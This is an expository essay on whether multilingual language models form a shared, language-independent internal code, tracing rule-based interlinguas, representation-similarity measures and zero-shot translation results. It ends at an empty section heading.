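# Do multilingual neural models learn a language-agnostic internal code?

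## What an interlingua is and where a neural network could hold one

An interlingua is a language-independent representation of meaning used as an intermediate step between the source and target text in translation. The idea comes from machine translation, where linguists spent decades trying to write interlinguas by hand, and neural translation revived it. A single neural network can now process and generate text in dozens of languages, and much of what it learns from one language carries over to the others. One explanation is that the network forms an interlingua during training, so that a Turkish sentence about rain and its Korean equivalent produce much the same pattern of numbers somewhere in the network.

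Most of the world's roughly seven thousand languages have little written text for a network to learn from. A shared code would let their speakers benefit from what the network learned in English or Chinese. It could also help researchers find out what a network is computing. If the network's internal states follow the same code in every language, researchers have only one code to decipher, and they might hope to put it into words.

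### Direct, transfer and interlingua systems

Until about 1990, most translation programs used dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. Hutchins (1995), in *Machine Translation*, divides these programs into direct, transfer and interlingua systems. A direct system translates from one specific language into another, such as Russian into English. It consists of a large bilingual dictionary and a single program, which analyses the Russian only as much as it needs to produce the English.

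An interlingua system translates in two steps. An analysis module turns Russian into the interlingua, and a generation module turns the interlingua into English. The analysis module contains nothing about English, and the generation module has no access to the Russian sentence, so the interlingua has to hold everything the generation module needs. As a compromise, transfer systems convert the Russian sentence into an abstract structure that still uses Russian categories, use bilingual rules to map that structure onto an English-oriented one, and generate the English from there.

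The usual argument for an interlingua is that it needs fewer components. Translating in every direction among n languages takes n(n − 1) direct systems but only 2n interlingua modules, one for analysis and one for generation per language. For the European Union's 24 official languages, that is 552 direct systems or 48 modules. Adding a twenty-fifth language would take 48 new direct systems or two new modules. The counts are equal at three languages, so the saving starts at four. A transfer design for the 24 languages would need 48 modules for analysis and generation plus 552 bilingual components, though these would be smaller than direct systems.

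Building the interlingua takes up much of the labour it saves. Hutchins points out that analysis must resolve every ambiguity in the source, because the result has to serve for translation into any language. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the standard example in 1960: "The box was in the pen." Readers take "pen" to mean an enclosure because they know that boxes do not fit inside writing pens, and grammar does not supply that knowledge. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle, since a program would need a vast encyclopedia. Present-day language models handle the sentence without trouble, so his conclusion was wrong, but he was right that resolving such ambiguities requires knowledge of the world.

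### Interlinguas that people wrote

Groups in Cambridge, Milan and Leningrad worked on interlinguas in the 1950s and 1960s. The Leningrad team, under Nikolai Andreev, wanted a complete artificial language with its own grammar and only the features most common across many languages. Between 1960 and 1971, Bernard Vauquois's group at Grenoble built a system for translating Russian mathematics and physics texts into French. Its intermediate code expressed the logical relations between predicates and their arguments but had no symbols of its own for words, so the system translated those with a bilingual dictionary. A group in Texas adopted a similar approach.

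By the mid-1970s both projects were in difficulty. Hutchins lists three causes: a failure at any level of analysis meant no output at all, the parsers produced too many partial analyses, and the abstract representation discarded the surface form of the source, which could have guided the choice of words and sentence structure in the target. Most researchers then moved to transfer systems, and interlinguas came back only in the later 1980s.

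One project that brought interlinguas back was Distributed Language Translation (DLT), which the engineer Toon Witkam started at BSO, a Dutch software company. Its interlingua was a form of Esperanto, a language constructed in the late nineteenth century. *DLT* (Witkam, 1988) describes a prototype that parsed an English sentence and produced every Esperanto version that the syntax allowed. It ranked these using a knowledge base of about 75,000 pairs of related Esperanto words, then had the user pick the intended meaning from English paraphrases. It translated the Esperanto into French without human help. The system did all its reasoning about meaning in Esperanto, so the builders would have to write that part only once for all languages.

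Witkam also chose Esperanto because the linguists, lexicographers and engineers who would maintain the system for years needed an interlingua they could read. But Esperanto, like any language people speak, contains ambiguities, and the team at first planned to modify it until none remained. In the retrospective *History and Heritage of the DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project* (2006), Witkam recalls that the team had abandoned nearly all of these changes by the end, because context and large collections of text had proved better at resolving ambiguity, and because a stock of translations already existed for unmodified Esperanto. The pilot ended in 1990. Estimates for a finished product ranged from 18 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) for simplified text in four languages to more than 200 million for unrestricted text in twelve, and BSO found no partner to pay for it.

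Universal Networking Language (UNL), which the United Nations University in Tokyo launched in 1996, uses graphs instead of a language that people could speak. According to UNL Archive's *The UNL Programme (1996-2015)*, each graph represents a sentence. In the graph for a sentence about a fat cat sitting on a mat, the nodes are concepts (cat, mat, sit, fat), labelled links mark who sits and where, and attributes on the nodes record tense and definiteness. "Peter killed John" and "John was killed by Peter" receive the same graph. Each concept is a nine-digit number, which the system displays with an English label for readability.

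The designers wanted a code that did not favour the language of any UN member state. Around 2000 they had dictionaries for fifteen languages. Work stopped in 2015, by which time funding had moved to statistical methods, and the foundation that ran the programme was dissolved in 2024.

### The trouble with rivers

French has two words for what English calls a "river". *Interlingual Lexical Organisation for Multilingual Lexical Databases in NADIA* (Sérasset, 1995) defines a *fleuve* as a large river that flows into the sea and a *rivière* as a rather small one that flows into another river. If an interlingua has a single concept RIVER, a French text translated into the interlingua and back may return with the wrong word, because the interlingua doesn't record which one the author used. If it has only the two specific concepts, the analysis of an English sentence has to pick one, often with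 nothing in the text to show which is right.

Sérasset's interlingual dictionary is the union of the word senses of all its languages, with links from broad senses, such as "river", to the narrower senses beneath them. In a small trial dictionary of general vocabulary, 135 French entries and their counterparts in other languages yielded 589 interlingual senses. About a tenth of these (58) were narrower senses that existed only because two languages divide meanings differently. For example, French *épouser*, "to marry", needed a split because Russian has different expressions for a man and for a woman who marries. Zajac (1996) nevertheless recommended this kind of minimal interlingua to projects with limited resources, since it limits the number of mappings between languages.

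UNL also kept every concept, arranging them in the three nested dictionaries described in UNL Archive's *Universal Words*. The core holds concepts for which presumably every language has a word, the next adds those with words in at least two language families, and the largest adds any concept that has a word in even one language. If a language lacks a word for a concept, a small graph spells it out. The inventory is open-ended by design, and "universal" means that any language can express the concept, however local its origin.

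Viegas (1998), in *Multilingual Computational Semantic Lexicons in Action*, objected that such schemes make words ambiguous in the language with fewer distinctions. If the code defines *rivière* and *fleuve* by where the water ends up, the entry for "river" has to list both destinations, an ambiguity that no English speaker would notice. Viegas proposed leaving such words vague and making the meaning more precise only when the target language requires it. For example, Spanish *en* covers both "in" and "on". A system doesn't need to separate them when working only in Spanish, but to translate *El plato está en la mesa* into English, it must work out that the plate is on the table.

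This is sensible, but it moves the work to the generation side, which may lack the information too. When the target language made finer distinctions than Esperanto and the context didn't show which word was right, DLT used the least specific word available. A neutral code therefore either keeps every language's distinctions, and grows with each language added, or drops some that later stages may be unable to recover.

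### Learning from translated text

The methods that displaced these projects learned from parallel text, which is the same content in two or more languages, aligned sentence by sentence. IBM's Candide project, whose first results appeared in 1988, used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. It aligned the words of matching sentences and estimated the probability that a given word in one language corresponded to a given word in the other. It used no grammar rules or interlingua. Hutchins reports that almost half of the phrases it translated matched the human version or were acceptable alternatives, which surprised most people in the field.

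Researchers who train systems on data need a cheap way to score them, and since 2002 the usual one has been BLEU. It compares a system's output with a human reference translation by counting shared runs of words. For run lengths n from one to four, let pₙ be the fraction of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, with repeats counted no more often than the reference contains them. Then

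BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4), where B = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)).

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference, so B penalises output that is too short. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU measures only overlap in wording. If the reference is "the river reaches the sea" and the system writes "the river flows into the sea", four of the system's six words match, as do two of its five pairs of adjacent words. No sequence of three words matches, so the sentence scores zero. Researchers therefore add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the score. Even then, scores are comparable only if they come from the same test set and target language.

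### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A table then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. "River" and the French *fleuve* are different tokens and begin with different vectors, so if the network represents them alike, it must do so at a later stage.

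The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position are an activation, or internal state. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. For position i and layer ℓ, in a model that reads from left to right,

h(ℓ+1, i) = h(ℓ, i) + f(h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, i)),

where h is the vector and f stands for what layer ℓ computes. One part of f, attention, brings in information from other positions. The other part, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. Because layers only add, there is a single running vector at each position that every layer reads from and writes to. Researchers call it the residual stream.

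After the last layer, the network rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the list. This gives every token a score, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. To write French, the network needs a final vector that scores *fleuve* above "river". Both ends of the stack are therefore tied to particular languages, and any code common to all languages has to be somewhere in between.

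A possible location for an interlingua is easier to identify in some architectures than in others. An encoder-decoder model, the classic design for neural translation, has one stack of layers that processes the source sentence and another that generates the target sentence using the first stack's output. This closely resembles the old division into analysis and generation, and the encoder's output is the obvious candidate for an interlingua. It is an imperfect candidate because the encoder produces one vector per source token, in source order, and nothing in the design forces it to discard the source language's wording. Decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, have a single stack that predicts the next token of one continuous text. They don't separate analysis from generation, so the place to look is the residual stream in the middle layers. Some older models have only an encoder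 and learn by filling in blanks in text.

Researchers also study smaller parts of the network, such as neurons. A neuron is a unit in a feed-forward block that computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back into the stream. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work studies features instead, which are directions in activation space that each represent one recognisable property. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. A model with a shared code might have one feature for rivers that is active in both English and French, and another that marks the text as French.

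Vectors also partly solve the river problem. A dictionary entry either makes a distinction or does not, while a network can give *fleuve* and *rivière* nearly the same vector, with a small difference that matters only when the output is French. However, a vector cannot supply information that the English sentence never contained.

Zero-shot transfer is the behaviour that first suggests a shared code. A model does a task in a language, or translates a language pair, without having had training examples of that task in that language or for that pair. A network might learn from Finnish–English and English–Korean parallel text and then translate Finnish directly into Korean, or learn to sort English film reviews into good and bad and then sort Thai ones. Either an interlingua or a pivot language, a real language through which the content passes, would explain this. Engineers have long used English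 as a pivot, with one system translating Finnish into English and another translating the English into Korean. Pivoting requires only 46 systems for the 24 languages, but it loses distinctions that the pivot language does not mark. French *tu* and *vous* both become "you" in English, so choosing between *du* and *Sie* when translating the English into German requires a guess. A network could in principle pivot internally, and its output alone might not reveal this.

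## What "language-agnostic" can mean, and how similarity is measured

Researchers compare a model's activations because its output may not reveal an internal pivot. Many conclude that a model is "language-agnostic", but they mean different things. Some mean that a sentence and its translation produce similar vectors. Others mean that the model does all its processing in a common code, which people might learn to read. Finding similar vectors does not establish that the model uses such a code.

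### Five claims

Let h_A(x) be the activation at some layer when the model reads content x in language A, and let s be a measure of similarity between vectors. *Alignment* means that translations of the same content lie closer together than different contents do:

s(h_A(x), h_B(x)) > s(h_A(x), h_B(y)) whenever x and y differ in content.

A stricter version also requires a sentence to be closer to its translation than to other sentences in its own language, so that s(h_A(x), h_B(x)) exceeds s(h_A(x), h_A(y)).

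*Interchangeability* means that a state computed from one language can replace the matching state from another and the model still works correctly. Alignment does not guarantee this, because two vectors of 4,000 numbers can score as almost identical while differing in a single coordinate that later layers might use to choose the output language. To test interchangeability, researchers have to replace one state with the other and check the model's output.

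*Neutrality* means that the shared space is no closer to one language than to the others. States can be interchangeable across languages even if the space isn't neutral. Suppose a model converts every input into the state that its English translation would have produced. A French sentence and its Korean translation then reach the same state and can replace each other, but the code is English. Researchers disagree about how closely real models resemble this example. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, while *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a shared space in the middle layers regardless of how much English dominates the training data.

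*Completeness* means that the shared space holds everything about the content that the model uses. A neutral space may hold much less. For example, it could represent only the topic of a sentence, equally well for all languages, while separate circuits for each language represent who did what to whom. In a milder case, the shared space might represent a French request but leave the degree of politeness, marked by *tu* or *vous*, to a part of the network that works only on French.

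*Readability* means that people can put what a state holds into words without losing what matters for the model's behaviour. A complete code is not necessarily readable. UNL's nine-digit concept numbers would be meaningless without the dictionary its designers wrote, and nobody has written one for a neural network. Readability does not require neutrality either, since a model that pivoted through English would be far from neutral and probably easier to read.

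Each claim can be partly true, or true only at some layers (layer 15 but not layer 30) or for some languages (Spanish but not Swahili). The usual similarity measures provide evidence about alignment, though some do so only indirectly.

### Four words in three dimensions

A toy example shows how much depends on the method. Suppose a model represents two animals in two languages with three numbers each:

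| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, −5) |
| dog | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, −5) |

The first two coordinates hold the animal and the third holds the language. The most common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. All four vectors have length √26. English "cat" and "dog" therefore have a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96, while the two cats have a cosine of (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92. By this measure the model groups words by language and hardly at all by meaning.

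However, English "cat" and French "dog" have an even lower cosine of −25/26, or −0.96. Searching only the French words for the vector nearest to English "cat" therefore finds French "cat", and the same search works for "dog". The toy model is aligned in the weaker sense but fails the stricter test.

The researcher now subtracts each language's mean, which is (0.5, 0.5, 5) for English and (0.5, 0.5, −5) for French. Both cat vectors become (0.5, −0.5, 0) and both dog vectors become (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Translations now have identical vectors, and the cosine between cat and dog is −1, so the researcher can report perfect alignment from the same four vectors.

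The researcher subtracted the means, but the model's later layers still receive the raw vectors, in which the sign of the third coordinate always identifies the language. If those layers use that sign to choose the output language, replacing the English vector for "cat" with the French one makes the model switch to French. Real models may work somewhat like this. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a small set of dimensions, at the same positions from the middle layers to the last, controls the switch into the target language.

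### Comparing whole sets of vectors

With real models, researchers run n sentences and their translations through the network and record the activations at one layer in two matrices, X for the sentences and Y for the translations. Each row corresponds to a sentence and each column to one coordinate of the activation. Papers on similarity measures usually call these coordinates neurons, although the word more strictly refers to the units of a feed-forward block.

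Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the sentences. It then repeats this, keeping each new pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions in which the vectors vary little, and another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the data.

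CCA scores stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, so rotating, stretching or shearing all the French vectors would not change the result. This is useful for comparing two separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not correspond. Within a single network it is a serious weakness, because later layers apply the same weights to French and English vectors and could not process the French ones correctly after such a transformation.

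Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is stricter. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y, it computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is high if sentences that resemble each other in English also resemble each other in French. CKA does not change if someone rotates all the French vectors together or scales them by the same factor, so it too can miss a mismatch that would matter to later layers. It also gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, and a few of these can settle the score. In the toy example CKA is exactly 1, because subtracting the means removes the only difference between the languages.

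### "BERT is not an interlingua"

These technical choices led to a dispute about multilingual BERT, a 12-layer encoder-only model that Google trained on Wikipedia articles in 102 languages. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) ran the same sentence pairs through the model in 28 languages, using Google Translate to produce half of them. They represented each input by the vector at a special marker that BERT's tokenizer places at the start, and used PWCCA to compare these vectors across languages.

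Similarity between languages was highest near the input and fell steadily through the network, rising only at the last layer. An interlingua should produce the opposite pattern, because deeper layers would discard language-specific features and keep the meaning. When Singh and colleagues grouped the languages by their similarity scores at layer 6, the resulting tree resembled linguists' family tree. Azerbaijani, Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek formed one branch even though they don't all use the same script. The team concluded that BERT divides its representation space by language, and does so more finely in deeper layers. They suspected that the tokenizer contributed to this structure, because a tree built only from the word fragments that languages share looked much like the trees from BERT's early layers.

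Other groups reported the opposite. Two months earlier, *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multi-lingual Language Representation Model* (2019) had applied SVCCA to multilingual BERT and found that a linear transformation could, to some extent, map one language's representations onto another's. Later studies using CKA found that the representations of different languages converged towards the middle layers and moderately diverged again near the output.

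Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, traced the contradiction to method. They reproduced both patterns using 10,000 sentence pairs between English and each of five other languages, then changed one choice at a time. The languages' representations diverged only when the researchers used both PWCCA and the marker's vector. The representations converged when the researchers used another index or replaced the marker's vector with the average of all the token vectors.

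This alone doesn't show which result to believe, so the two also ran a test that needs no index. For each English sentence, they found the closest of the 10,000 sentences in the other language and checked whether it was the translation. With the marker's vector, accuracy was almost zero in layers 0 to 4. It improved in later layers, but averaging the tokens was still about 30 percentage points more accurate. The marker's vector summarizes the sentence only in BERT's last layer, where training uses it to predict whether one sentence follows another, so in earlier layers Singh and colleagues had been comparing vectors that contained little of the sentence's meaning.

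Languages can be aligned and still group by family. Del and Fishel compared 378 pairs of languages and again found Slavic languages close to each other and Estonian close to Finnish, all within a space that most languages shared. A few languages were outside that space, chiefly Urdu and Hindi, and possibly Swahili and Thai.

In 2021, Del and Fishel recommended using SVCCA or CKA to compare token averages. A year later, in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), they found a case in which CKA failed. They trained three small encoders on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The encoders differed only in how their layers rescale vectors. They then trained each model on a sentence-classification task in English and tested it in other languages. All three scored 0.72 in French and between 0.70 and 0.72 in Bulgarian. Yet in one of them, CKA fell to about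 zero halfway up the network and stayed there. In those layers, the sentence-matching test still found the right French translation more than half the time. A second training run from a different random start gave the same CKA scores.

Their alternative, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), relies on the fact that both languages pass through the same network. It compares each coordinate with itself:

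ANC = (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(Xⱼ, Yⱼ)|,

where d is the number of coordinates and Xⱼ and Yⱼ are the values of coordinate j over the English sentences and their translations. A classifier trained on English attaches a weight to each coordinate, so it will work on French only if the coordinates behave alike. ANC is high in the encoder on which CKA failed. It also shows languages converging and then separating in larger models, including decoder-only ones.

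ANC depends on coordinates matching one to one, so it gives a low score if languages encode shared information in different combinations of coordinates. Like CKA, it ignores a constant offset between languages, and it counts a coordinate that rises in English and falls in French as a match. Its validation is also somewhat circular. Del and Fishel decided in advance that a good index should show the convergence earlier studies reported, and they accepted ANC partly because it did.

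Researchers still disagree about whether models divide their feature space by language. Basirat (2025) concluded in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* that decoder-only models progressively develop a distinct feature space for each language.

### Measures of how far languages mix

Two newer measures test whether vectors from different languages occupy the same region, without comparing translated pairs. In *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Shani and Basirat (2025) asked whether models translate internally into a dominant language. They pooled the vectors of all languages at a layer and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They kept enough directions to account for 98% of the variance and fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each language's vectors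 in the reduced space. If many Spanish tokens fitted the English distribution better than the Spanish one, the model might be translating Spanish into English internally.

They tested two models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and found only weak signs of this. The languages overlapped most in the middle layers, but most tokens fitted their own language best, and the rest were not concentrated in any one language. A version of this method computes λ, the fraction of tokens that fit some other language better than their own. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so λ ignores the directions that PCA drops, however important they are to the model. In the toy example, the third coordinate accounts for 98% of the variance, so the threshold would keep the language and discard the difference between a cat and a dog.

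Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, proposed Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), which uses the full vectors. It represents each sentence by the average of its token vectors and finds the sentence's nearest neighbours among the sentences of all languages. With five neighbours and a threshold of three, one of the settings they tried, the score for language A combines two fractions:

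bridge = the share of A's sentences that have at least three other languages among their five neighbours

reach = the share of the other languages that appear at least once among the neighbours of A's sentences

ILO(A) = 2 × bridge × reach / (bridge + reach)

The overall score is averaged over languages and ranges from 0 (complete separation) to 1 (complete mixing). Each language has about a thousand sentences, and a single stray neighbour is enough to count a language as reached, so the score probably depends mostly on the bridge fraction. If reach is 1, an ILO of 0.63 means about 46% of sentences have such a mixed neighbourhood.

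In the toy example, each word's nearest neighbour is the other word in its own language. With one neighbour counted per word, ILO is therefore 0, while CKA for the same four vectors is 1.

A high ILO is compatible with alignment but does not demonstrate it, because ILO measures only which language each neighbour is in, not whether it has the same meaning. When researchers compute ILO on single tokens, a French comma surrounded by Turkish, Thai and Russian commas counts as fully mixed. This could matter in practice, because Shani and Basirat found that the tokens that most clearly crossed into another language's cloud were mainly function words, cognates and other shared vocabulary.

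### Twenty-one models, four measures

Papers that introduce a new measure usually present evidence that it outperforms the old ones. For instance, *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) introduced NeuronXA and found that it tracked multilingual performance and transfer better than CKA, SVCCA and ANC. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, who were not introducing a measure of their own, compared CKA, ANC, λ and ILO on 21 decoder-only models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (September 2026).

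The models come from five families. BLOOM, XGLM and Qwen3 are multilingual by design, SmolLM3 supports a handful of languages, and OPT saw almost nothing but English. The researchers computed every measure on 1,012 sentences in ten languages. For ILO, as for λ, they compared single tokens, 10,000 per language, where Wilie and colleagues had compared whole sentences. They then trained each model on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in up to nine other languages without further training. The average result is the model's transfer score. These are six of the models:

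| Model | ILO | ANC | λ | CKA | Directions holding 98% of variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 20 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.65 |

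The measures disagree most about XGLM. It is no more multilingual than OPT by λ, although it was trained on 30 languages and transfers far better, but it is about as multilingual as the largest BLOOM model by ILO.

Holmström and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to find out which measure tracks transfer. The correlation is 1 if ranking the models by a measure gives the same order as ranking them by transfer score, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

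| | ILO | ANC | λ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with transfer, 21 models | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Controlling for model size | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Without the OPT family | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Tasks with a significant correlation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| p-value within families | 0.014 | 0.40 | 0.056 | 0.93 |

The last row shows the hardest test. Model families differ in training data and architecture, among other things, so a measure could correlate with transfer merely because it differs between families such as Qwen and OPT. The researchers therefore shuffled transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled scores produced a correlation as strong as the real one. Only ILO passed, while ANC separates families with high transfer scores from those with low ones but does not reliably rank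 models within a family.

Even ILO does not always rise with transfer. The largest XGLM model has the best transfer score in its family, about 0.60, but the lowest ILO, 0.24. Wilie and colleagues wrote that their measure does not predict transfer, because a model can mix its languages well and still lose details a task requires.

### Why the measures disagree

Holmström and colleagues trace the disagreement to anisotropy, the tendency of activations to lie in a narrow cone. At the layers where sharing peaks, two activations picked at random have an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99, whatever the tokens mean. Adding a fourth coordinate of 50 to all four words in the toy example has a similar effect, giving every pair a cosine of about 0.98 or more. The two words for "cat" still have a higher cosine than English "cat" and French "dog", but only by 0.0004.

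Subtracting this common offset changed the token-based ILO scores by at most 0.010, but changed scores based on whole sentences by up to 0.127. The offset therefore explains little of what the token-based scores measure. The results also depend on how unevenly the vectors vary around their mean. The vectors have 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions, but in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and every BLOOM model except the smallest, two directions account for 98% of the variance at the layer where λ peaks. The PCA step in λ keeps only those two directions.

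To see what PCA drops, the researchers trained probes, simple linear classifiers that guess the language from the activation. At layers with high λ, a probe limited to the two retained directions did no better than chance, while one that used only the discarded directions was right 96–99% of the time. The network still held information about language, but not in the directions used to compute λ. This explains the scores. Without that information, a token's own language would rank first among ten equally common languages about one time in ten, so λ should be about 0.90, as it is for Qwen3-8B. In XGLM the variance is spread over thousands of directions, PCA keeps the information about language, and λ is close to zero.

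CKA has the opposite problem, with scores between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models. Holmström and colleagues suggest that the common direction of the cone inflates these scores. But their formula subtracts each column's mean, which removes a constant offset. CKA's heavy weighting of high-variance directions seems a more likely cause. Anisotropy doesn't prevent the models themselves from transferring well, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are among the most anisotropic and transfer best.

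Given the full activation, the probes identified the input language at least 96% of the time at every layer of all 21 models. If "language-agnostic" means that a state contains no trace of the input language, none of these models has a language-agnostic layer. The models resemble the toy example, where the animals match across languages but one coordinate still records the language. Probes can't show whether later layers use this information. Testing that requires changing the states and observing the output.

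### When sharing begins

Holmström and colleagues also applied the measures to saved copies of BLOOM and SmolLM3 from different points in training, and they describe the onset of sharing as a phase transition. In the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, λ jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and ILO jumped over the same interval. The 560-million-parameter version showed no such jump during training. Qwen3-0.6B is about as small but shows much more sharing, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Instruction tuning, which is later training on examples of tasks and answers, raised the smaller BLOOM's ILO from 0.25 to 0.37.

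The onset may be less sudden than it looks. No copy was saved between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the change could have taken up to 90,000 steps. λ also tends to jump once two directions hold 98% of the variance, even if the languages have been converging slowly. Across the BLOOM models, ILO rose more gradually than λ, and CKA and ANC were already substantial in the earliest copies. SmolLM3 already had a λ of 0.81 in its first saved copy, at step 40,000, so its onset was not observed. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) likewise describes a shift from language-specific to shared neurons during pre-training in three other models. The evidence that sharing increases during training is stronger than the evidence that it increases abruptly.

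### Limits of the comparison, and the languages it leaves out

The 21 models belong to only five families, so Holmström and colleagues count them as closer to five independent cases. They didn't test encoders such as BERT, on which much of the earlier literature depends, and they adopted the settings of λ and ILO without trying others. All four measures correlate somewhat with how much vocabulary the tokenizer shares between languages. The correlations with transfer don't show that sharing improves transfer, because more varied training data could improve both. Given these limits, Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO only as the measure that withstood their checks, not as a validated measure of sharing, and advise reporting it with figures on anisotropy.

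The comparison covers ten languages, all well represented in training data and three of them Romance. It therefore doesn't show whether ILO is reliable for languages like Swahili or Telugu, where researchers most need a reliable measure.

Wilie and colleagues studied 31 languages, 13 of them low-resource, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. ANC was high between languages with plentiful data and lower for pairs that included a low-resource language. It was also higher within a language family or region than across them. In a two-dimensional map of Aya Expanse's middle layer, English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian, and Chinese with French, but some sentences in other languages lay outside any overlap. They describe a core region where languages share meanings, surrounded by fragments that the model has not integrated into it. Because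 most of the high-resource languages in the study are Indo-European, they could not fully separate the effect of data from that of how closely languages are related.

The overlap is also easy to damage. Wilie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems in one language at a time, and ILO fell from about the fourth layer on and did not recover. After training on English, the model's accuracy rose from 17.6% to 43.2% in English but fell from 11.6% to 6.4% in Bengali. They then repeated the training but froze the first 12 layers and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. ILO stayed near its original level, and accuracy reached 46.8% in English and 20.4% in Bengali. In Telugu, where the original model had solved no problems, accuracy reached 16.4%, compared with 2.4% without freezing. These results fit the idea that transfer depends on the overlap, although freezing a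 third of the network also preserves much more than the overlap.

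## Translation between language pairs the system was never trained on

Zero-shot translation tests whether a model can use what its languages share, which a similarity score cannot measure. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, reported the first system that could translate between language pairs it had not been trained on.

### One model and a marker for the target language

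Earlier multilingual systems usually had a separate encoder or decoder for each language. Johnson and colleagues used one encoder and one decoder for all of them, with a common vocabulary of about 32,000 word fragments. Their only change to the input was a marker at the start of each source sentence that named the target language, and nothing identified the source language.

"Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System: Enabling Zero-Shot Translation" tests zero-shot translation from Portuguese into Spanish by putting the Spanish marker in front of a Portuguese sentence. It tests one model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and another also trained on the reverse of each.

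| System | Portuguese–Spanish training examples | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, two directions learned | none | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, four directions learned | none | 24.75 |
| Two steps through English | none | 30.91 |
| Single-pair system | all available | 31.50 |
| Four-direction model with brief extra training | about a tenth as many | 31.77 |

Zero-shot translation worked, but not as well as translating through English, and the gap was wider for unrelated languages. From Spanish into Japanese, a larger model scored 9.14 BLEU zero-shot and 18.00 through English.

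To see how the model represented sentences, Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean and had a model translate each version into the other two languages. Before each output word, the decoder receives a context vector, a weighted average of the encoder's outputs. The 444 translations produced 9,978 of these vectors, which the researchers plotted with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other. The points clustered by meaning. For example, one cluster contained every translation of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, whichever language it came from. The researchers read this as evidence of an interlingua.

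In the map for the two-direction Portuguese–Spanish model, one large region away from the trained directions contained mostly zero-shot translations, and these tended to be worse. Zero-shot translations whose vectors lay further from those of the same sentence in a trained direction tended to have lower BLEU scores. The correlation was −0.42, so distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in BLEU. The maps show alignment for some sentences, but t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so even a tight cluster doesn't establish that the vectors are interchangeable.

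The team also fed the model weighted mixtures of two language markers. As the weight shifted between Japanese and Korean, the output usually switched languages near the halfway point. In one example, as the weight shifted from Russian to Belarusian, the output passed through Ukrainian and the sentence kept its meaning. The choice of output language seems to be at least partly separate from the content.

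### Output in the wrong language

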